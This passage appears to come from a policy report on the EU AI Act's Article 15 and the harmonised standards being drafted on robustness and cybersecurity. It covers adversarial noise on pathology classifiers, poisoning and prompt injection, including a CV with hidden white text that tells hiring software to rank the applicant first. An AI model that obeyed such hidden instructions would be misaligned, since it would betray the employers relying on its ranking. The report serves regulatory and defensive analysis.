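Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. A hospital could run the classifier alongside its radiologists for a month and have them review each disagreement. This can reveal problems that no planned test covered, though two reviewers may judge the same evidence differently. For a medical classifier, the minimum seems to be a statistical test at several hospitals, with a trial in use to catch what the test misses. Proofs are most useful against small, deliberate alterations.

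### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Some researchers think that a model must give up some accuracy to become robust. A hypothetical example conveys the central idea of *Robustness may be at odds with accuracy*, a 2019 paper by Tsipras and colleagues that Tamponi and colleagues cite. In the example, one visible feature of a tumour identifies its subtype 95% of the time and is hard to tamper with, while hundreds of faint textures together identify it 99% of the time but are easy to disturb. A model that uses the textures is 99% accurate on clean images but fails under attack, while one that ignores them is 95% accurate in both cases. Better training cannot avoid this trade-off, because the extra four percentage points come from the fragile textures.

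Nolte and colleagues set out both sides of the dispute. The argument against an unavoidable trade-off is that real images of different subtypes may differ by more than an attacker can change them. If so, some model can be both accurate and robust, and the losses seen so far come from imperfect training methods.

The kidney study offers some support to each side. Hardening ResNet lowered its AUROC on clean images by only 0.006, less than the variation between repeated runs, but lowered it by 0.028 on the stomach-cancer task. Switching from ResNet to the vision transformer made the classifier much more robust with almost no loss of accuracy, which suggests that at least part of the trade-off depends on the choice of model. Hardening the transformer lowered its AUROC on clean images by 0.020 and made it perform slightly worse under the weakest attack.

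A provider has to decide how much accuracy to give up for protection against attacks that may never come. Article 9 allows it to balance the two, but it can defend its choice only if it has measured both. It should report clean and attacked performance for the same version of the model, because 0.960 from the ordinary ResNet and 0.932 from the hardened one are not results that a single model achieved.

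### The attacks in paragraph 5 and the limits of defence

Adversarial examples, which the Act also calls "model evasion", are only one item in Article 15(5). In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something wrong. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a ready-made component that the developer builds on, such as a pre-trained network. Confidentiality attacks extract secret information, such as whether a certain patient's scan was in the training data. The last item, "model flaws", is a weakness rather than an attack, and the Act does not define it. The kidney study tested only evasion, so even good results would not show resilience to the other items.

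Success against one form of evasion also does not guarantee success against another. Hardening cut the main attack's success rate against ResNet from 50% to 7% at the highest of the three strengths. The success rate of AdvDrop, which removes image detail instead of adding noise, rose from 56% to 76%. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that hardening requires precise knowledge of the future attack, which a provider seldom has.

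They recommended vision transformers for wide use in pathology because of their "inherent protection". Many current pathology models are transformers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* that a single fixed noise pattern could reduce the accuracy of seven of them. The researchers developed the pattern on one model and needed no access to the inner workings of the other six. On tumour images from a collection not used to develop the pattern, accuracy fell by between 16.1% and 51.6%, depending on the model.

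This does not refute the 2022 result. If Wang and colleagues measured noise on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, their pattern was about fifty times stronger than the strongest attack in the table above, though still very hard to see. In the 2022 study, noise of roughly that strength fooled the transformer on more than half the tiles. Transformers seem to resist very faint noise better, but a provider that relied on the architecture alone would have a weak case under Article 15(5).

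No provider can promise complete protection, because a test covers only the attacks someone thought to include, a proof covers only changes within a stated limit, and attackers can look for something outside both. Paragraph 5 allows for this. In the European Commission's text, the measures must, where appropriate, "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, and a duty to respond would make little sense if prevention always worked. A provider should therefore be able to show how it would discover a successful attack and withdraw or repair the model, as well as how often its defences held in the laboratory.

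### From the model to the whole system

The kidney study's figures are all for images that an attacker has already altered. In a hospital, the attacker would first have to reach those images between the slide scanner and the model. Access controls and checks for altered files could stop the attack even if the model were easy to fool.

Buscemi and colleagues sort their checks by whether they examine the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product. Of their seven checks for Article 15, only calibration targets the model, so a provider that submitted only model tests would not cover most of them. The others include causing faults on purpose to see whether the system recovers, checking that spare components can take over, and confirming that a person can step in after a failure.

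According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the redundancy and fail-safe plans in paragraph 4 mean in practice that a backup takes over from a failed component, the system withholds an output when its confidence is too low, or it shuts down when it detects a predefined error.

Withholding uncertain results could have helped in the scan example. With the new scanner, the classifier clears 894 scans, including those of 20 patients with disease. Suppose the system sends the 100 cleared scans closest to the cut-off to a radiologist, and these include 14 of the 20. If the radiologist recognises 12, the system as a whole misses 8 patients instead of 20, which raises its sensitivity to 84%, although the model's is still 60%. The radiologist has to read 100 extra scans, and the method works only if the model's errors lie near the cut-off. An adversarial example may produce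 a wrong answer with high confidence, in which case the system would not send the scan to the radiologist.

Redundancy has similar limits. A second copy of the classifier keeps the service running if a server fails, but it will misclassify the new scanner's images in the same way. A different model might not, so disagreement between the two could serve as a warning. That warning may fail during an attack, because the noise pattern of Wang and colleagues also worked on two convolutional networks, cutting the accuracy of one from 93% to 47% on one set of images.

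Gardhouse and colleagues criticise Article 15 for treating robustness mainly as resilience to technical faults. They are concerned about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and may pursue a goal in ways nobody intended. They consider the article's concepts well suited to image recognition, where developers can compare outputs with labelled test data. Even there, the emphasis on backups draws providers' attention to component failures, while a changed scanner can cause errors even when every component works normally.

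### Compliance through other cybersecurity laws

A Cybersecurity Act certificate or a declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act can help a provider show that it meets paragraph 5, but how much depends on what the document covers. A certificate for secure logins and software updates would help show that outsiders cannot easily reach the kidney classifier's images. It would not show how the model handles an altered image, so the provider would have to demonstrate that separately.

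The Cyber Resilience Act requires secure design and a process for handling vulnerabilities. Under its Article 12(1), the product's declaration of conformity must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The provider then needs no separate procedure, but still has to work out what level is appropriate. This route is unavailable for many medical systems, because the Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, excludes products covered by the EU's medical device regulations. A company selling either classifier as a medical device would have to use a certificate, a harmonised standard once one exists, or its own evidence.

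## The standards meant to make the duties measurable

No harmonised standard under the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity yet. The committee responsible for writing them is JTC 21, a joint committee on artificial intelligence that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission sent the two bodies a formal request, known as M/593, for standards on ten subjects, including the three in Article 15. The deadline was 30 April 2025.

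### From the 2023 request to late 2026

JTC 21 could not rely on existing international standards alone. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, most of them protect the aims of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. The committee therefore had to write much of the text itself, and its members often struggled to agree even on what a new standard should cover.

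In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission later said the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. In 2025 it also replaced its request for the standards with a version based on the final Act.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure. Under the plan in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups for final comments. Each draft would still go to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment and the national members vote. If the vote was positive, the boards would publish the standard without the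 usual second vote. Comments from the enquiry would wait until the next edition, so the published standard could contain mistakes that had already been pointed out.

Several committee members warned that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken consensus and could have serious unintended consequences, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's summary of the dispute. The fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where experts have to decide what level of error is acceptable as well as how to measure it. But the longer the standards were delayed, the longer providers had only the word "appropriate" to work from.

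The national members could still stop a draft, and they soon did. The enquiry on the quality management standard, prEN 18286, closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, according to the *Artificial intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs for JTC 21's group on inclusiveness. After revisions, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard as EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. It took effect under the Act on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert.

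CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* explains that EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The standard does not fill the gap in Article 15. A company that sells a credit-scoring system can follow it to show that it has a proper procedure for testing recall, but not that a recall of 60% is good enough.

Work on accuracy and robustness has slipped further. In May 2025 DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project list from the German standards body, put both subjects in Part 2 of prEN 18229, a planned framework for trustworthy AI. In February 2026 ETUC expected the working group's final version to go to the Commission almost immediately. But a Luxembourg government list from July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), shows only three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. DIN gives 4 August 2026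 as the start date for a new Part 4 on accuracy and a Part 5 on robustness. The listings do not explain the split. They may also mislead buyers, because in November DIN still listed Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness" above a description of a standard on transparency.

| Document | Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, 14 October 2026 |
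| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project started 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project started 4 August 2026 |

EN 18286 took about eleven months to go from enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, the accuracy and robustness drafts would have to enter enquiry by about January 2027 for the Commission to cite them before Article 15 begins to apply to credit scoring in December 2027. The process could be faster if JTC 21 reuses the text from February 2026 and the members approve it at the first vote.

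### Inside the draft cybersecurity standard

Of the three subjects, only cybersecurity has a draft that has reached the enquiry stage. The free sample of that draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions. It shows only the headings of Clauses 4 to 12, the annexes and the last few definitions, and a reader has to buy the draft to see the rest.

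The headings still show how the standard would work. The provider first sets up a framework that connects threats, vulnerabilities and measures (clause 5). It then determines the circumstances in which the system operates (clause 6), the system's vulnerabilities (clause 7), the threats to it (clause 8) and the resulting risks, including which are acceptable (clause 9). For the kidney-cancer classifier, the circumstances might be a hospital that stores slide images on a shared server. The vulnerability is that faint noise can change the model's answer, and the threat is that someone with access to the server adds the noise. The risk depends on how likely such an attack is and how much harm a wrong tumour subtype would do.

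Clause 10 covers the measures, with separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five items in Article 15(5), from data poisoning to model flaws. "Control" here means limiting the consequences of an attack over time. A provider dealing with altered slides might harden the model, check files for changes, send suspect slides to a pathologist, retrain the model after an attack, and require a second reading of every slide until the new version is ready.

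Clause 11 covers testing, including when to test during the system's life and how to combine several attacks in one exercise. One subclause covers assumptions about what the attacker knows. These can decide the result, because an attacker who can study a model's inner workings can usually do more damage than one who sees only its outputs. A provider that assumes the attacker knows little will get better test results but may underestimate the danger, since Wang and colleagues found that an attack developed on one model can work on others.

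The subclause on acceptance criteria should define when a test result is good enough. The contents list places it on the same page as the previous subclause and the start of clause 12, so it is too short to include numerical limits for each attack and each kind of system. It probably describes how providers should set their own. According to the scope, the standard provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. A rule requiring the provider to set a maximum attack success rate before testing, and then stay below it, would be objective in the sense that an auditor could check it. But the auditor could not use that rule to judge whether the maximum should have been 5% or 20%.

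The draft also leaves out conventional cybersecurity, such as the protection of servers and networks. The hospital's access controls, for example, fall under other standards. Following prEN 18282 therefore covers only part of a system's security.

### Gaps in Article 15(5) that the draft tries to fill

One complaint about Article 15(5) is that it lists "model flaws" without defining them. The draft defines a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system. A note adds that flaws exist independently of external attacks, which conflicts with the definition, because a weakness that nobody has exploited yet would not count as a flaw. Changing the wording to "can be exploited", which the draft already uses for "operational vulnerability", would solve the problem. Even as written, the definition gives providers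 four places to look for flaws, which the Act does not.

Another complaint is that paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, while paragraph 4, on robustness, also mentions organisational measures. Many attacks succeed because of poor organisation, for instance when nobody checks where a pre-trained model came from. The scope of prEN 18282 includes organisational solutions, and the draft defines a "measure" as a technical or organisational action. However, its annex on organisational controls, which covers management systems and good software engineering, contains only recommendations. Part of the reason may be the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, under which requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

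The draft also covers prompt injection, an attack on language models that Article 15(5) does not name. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters instructions into the system to make it act against its intended use. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in material the system will process later. For example, a job applicant might use white text on a white background in a CV to instruct hiring software to rank them first. The definition of direct prompt injection does not exclude authorised users, which supports the view of Nolte and colleagues that jailbreaks are a cybersecurity matter.

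It is less clear how much protection the draft requires against prompt injection. The threats to generative models are covered in about a page, under a single heading at the end of clause 10, while each of the older attacks has five separate headings. No heading in the clause on testing mentions these threats, though the provisions on combined attacks may cover them. This coverage seems inadequate for a hiring system built on a language model, where prompt injection is probably a more likely attack than tampering with the training data.

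### Alternative measures

The introduction to prEN 18282 lets a provider replace a technique in the standard that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure, as long as the provider can justify the choice in the technical documentation.

There is a good case for such a rule. Defences against attacks on AI are immature, and a measure that helps in one setting can cause harm in another. Hardening, for example, made the kidney classifier more vulnerable to one kind of attack. A standard that required hardening everywhere would have forced some providers to make their systems worse. A provider that buys a model may also be unable to retrain it.

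Providers could come to treat "not reasonably attainable" as meaning "expensive". The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, so it would both write the justification and decide whether it is convincing. An authority might not read the file until after an attack. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's checklist, under which a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. The condition about justification is in the introduction, where standards normally don't put requirements, so it is unclear how much weight it would carry.

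A better version would require the alternative measure to pass the same test as the one it replaces. For example, a provider that relies on file checks instead of hardening its model would have to show that attacks on the whole system, including the checks, succeed no more often than they would against a hardened model. This would keep the flexibility and give an auditor something to verify.

### What the robustness standards measure

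The most detailed material on robustness is in the ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards on neural networks. Part 1, the technical report that the European bodies have adopted, is an overview of test methods. Part 2 covers formal methods, and Part 3, which was in its final ballot until April 2026, will cover statistical ones.

The December 2025 draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), sets out a procedure that covers a system's whole life. At the start, the developer specifies which disturbances the network has to withstand, sets thresholds and justifies them in writing. If the developer can't set a threshold that early, it has to set one during development, based on the network's ordinary performance. It then tests the network against each disturbance separately where possible, and against meaningful combinations,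 such as a new scanner used at a lower radiation dose. Once the network is in use, the developer must regularly collect representative data and test again with the same thresholds, more often where the risks are higher.

The draft also counts a change in the mix of users as a robustness concern. Its example is a German speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women. Suppose it is right 95% of the time for men and 85% for women, or 90% overall. If 80% of the actual speakers are women, its accuracy falls to 87%, although neither the recogniser nor the way people speak has changed.

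In the earlier example of the replaced scanner, this procedure would have required the developer to test for the change, provided the developer had listed new scanners among the disturbances. But the draft lets developers set the threshold themselves, so a developer who set it in terms of plain accuracy and gave a plausible justification could still have passed.

The draft requires tests on both the old and the new data for systems that keep learning. If a lender updated a credit model during a recession, the model would still have to work for applicants like those from better years. But neither dataset would include outcomes for people the lender refused, and the series does not apply to the many credit models that are not neural networks.

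### General rules or rules for each use

Tamponi and colleagues predicted in November 2025 that Part 3 would not be specific enough to guide providers in so many different settings, and the draft published a month later supports their prediction. They argue that a general standard without thresholds lets providers make arbitrary choices, which encourages superficial compliance. They also point out that in its 2023 request, the Commission asked for verifiable specifications and, where relevant, provisions on particular domains and uses. Under that request, a standard that could not cover every purpose had to at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to apply them.

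Under the proposal, general standards would define terms and principles. Standards for each domain would list the relevant disturbances, trace them to the system's use, data and model, and suggest remedies. The standards bodies would also run a public repository of tests, metrics and benchmarks, to which providers could add new methods without waiting years for a revised standard.

The JRC prefers a small number of general standards, with additions for specific sectors or technologies where necessary. It accepts that these standards cannot prescribe metrics and thresholds for every system, so it says they should set clear criteria for choosing metrics and thresholds, which would let a provider show that its choices are appropriate. It wants the requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", because a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. It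 also warns that too many requirements would be counterproductive, especially if they are abstract.

Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible for standards to be both this general and this useful. The disagreement is about whether a rule for choosing a threshold can rule out bad thresholds. Suppose two companies that sell tuberculosis classifiers both follow a general rule to pick the metric that reflects the more harmful error and to justify the drop they allow. One allows sensitivity to fall by two percentage points on a new scanner and the other allows ten, and both justify their choice. A hospital can't treat their certificates as equivalent. A tuberculosis standard could set the limit at five points for both and specify how many diseased scans the test must include.

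Tamponi and colleagues have the better argument about what would make the duties measurable, but their plan needs many more standards from a system that took more than three years to produce its first. The repository has weaknesses too. Its contents would be informative only, and someone would need to vet the entries because providers have an interest in proposing tests that their own products pass.

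JTC 21 seems to be following the JRC's approach. The planned accuracy standard is "not specific to any particular sector", according to the entry *AI trustworthiness framework* in StandICT's database of standards work. Two other drafts are divided by technology rather than by sector. One, prEN 18281, covers evaluation methods for computer vision, and the other covers language processing. A tuberculosis classifier and a face recognition system would both come under prEN 18281, although their errors do very different kinds of harm.

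A general standard could still be useful if it required every provider of a classifier to report both kinds of error at the cut-off its customers will use, give the margin of uncertainty, and fix the permitted drop before testing. The two tuberculosis companies could go on choosing different limits, but a hospital would see the difference before buying either product.

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, which could also make systems comparable by giving every provider the same test data and conditions. The Commission appears to have published none for Article 15 by late 2026. Tamponi and colleagues note that the Act does not settle what counts as an appropriate benchmark or who should maintain it. Researchers have built their own, such as RobustBench for adversarial attacks and WILDS for distribution shift, but a good score on either is weak evidence of how a system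 will perform at a particular hospital or lender. Benchmarks can also become obsolete within months, partly because developers learn to do well on them.

### Who decides, and what happens if the standards fail

Setting a limit on missed tuberculosis cases means judging how much harm to accept, so it is important to know who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that large companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public could not find out who its experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents.

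The Commission replied that it did not hold the affiliations and that drafting was the job of the standards bodies. It cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. ETUC cautions that the survey's 146 responses, from 195 eligible participants, may not be fully representative. A headcount also does not show who does most of the drafting.

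The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. The Ombudsman still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness, but the standards bodies do not have to follow these suggestions.

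Access to the texts of the standards remains a problem. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as applying only to standards it has cited in the Official Journal. Stakeholders can review a draft during its public enquiry, but on this interpretation the Commission has no duty to release the measures and acceptance criteria in prEN 18282 until it is too late to change them in the first edition.

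If the standards come too late or prove inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. A provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent, a stricter condition than the one for alternative measures in prEN 18282. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. Drafting specifications would take time, so waiting for that assessment could leave providers with neither standards nor specifications by December 2027.

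In October 2026, the Commission also proposed reforming the EU's general regulation on standardisation. *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), published by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, summarises a hearing in March whose topics included speed and wider participation. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, so it is unlikely to help with the first standards for Article 15.
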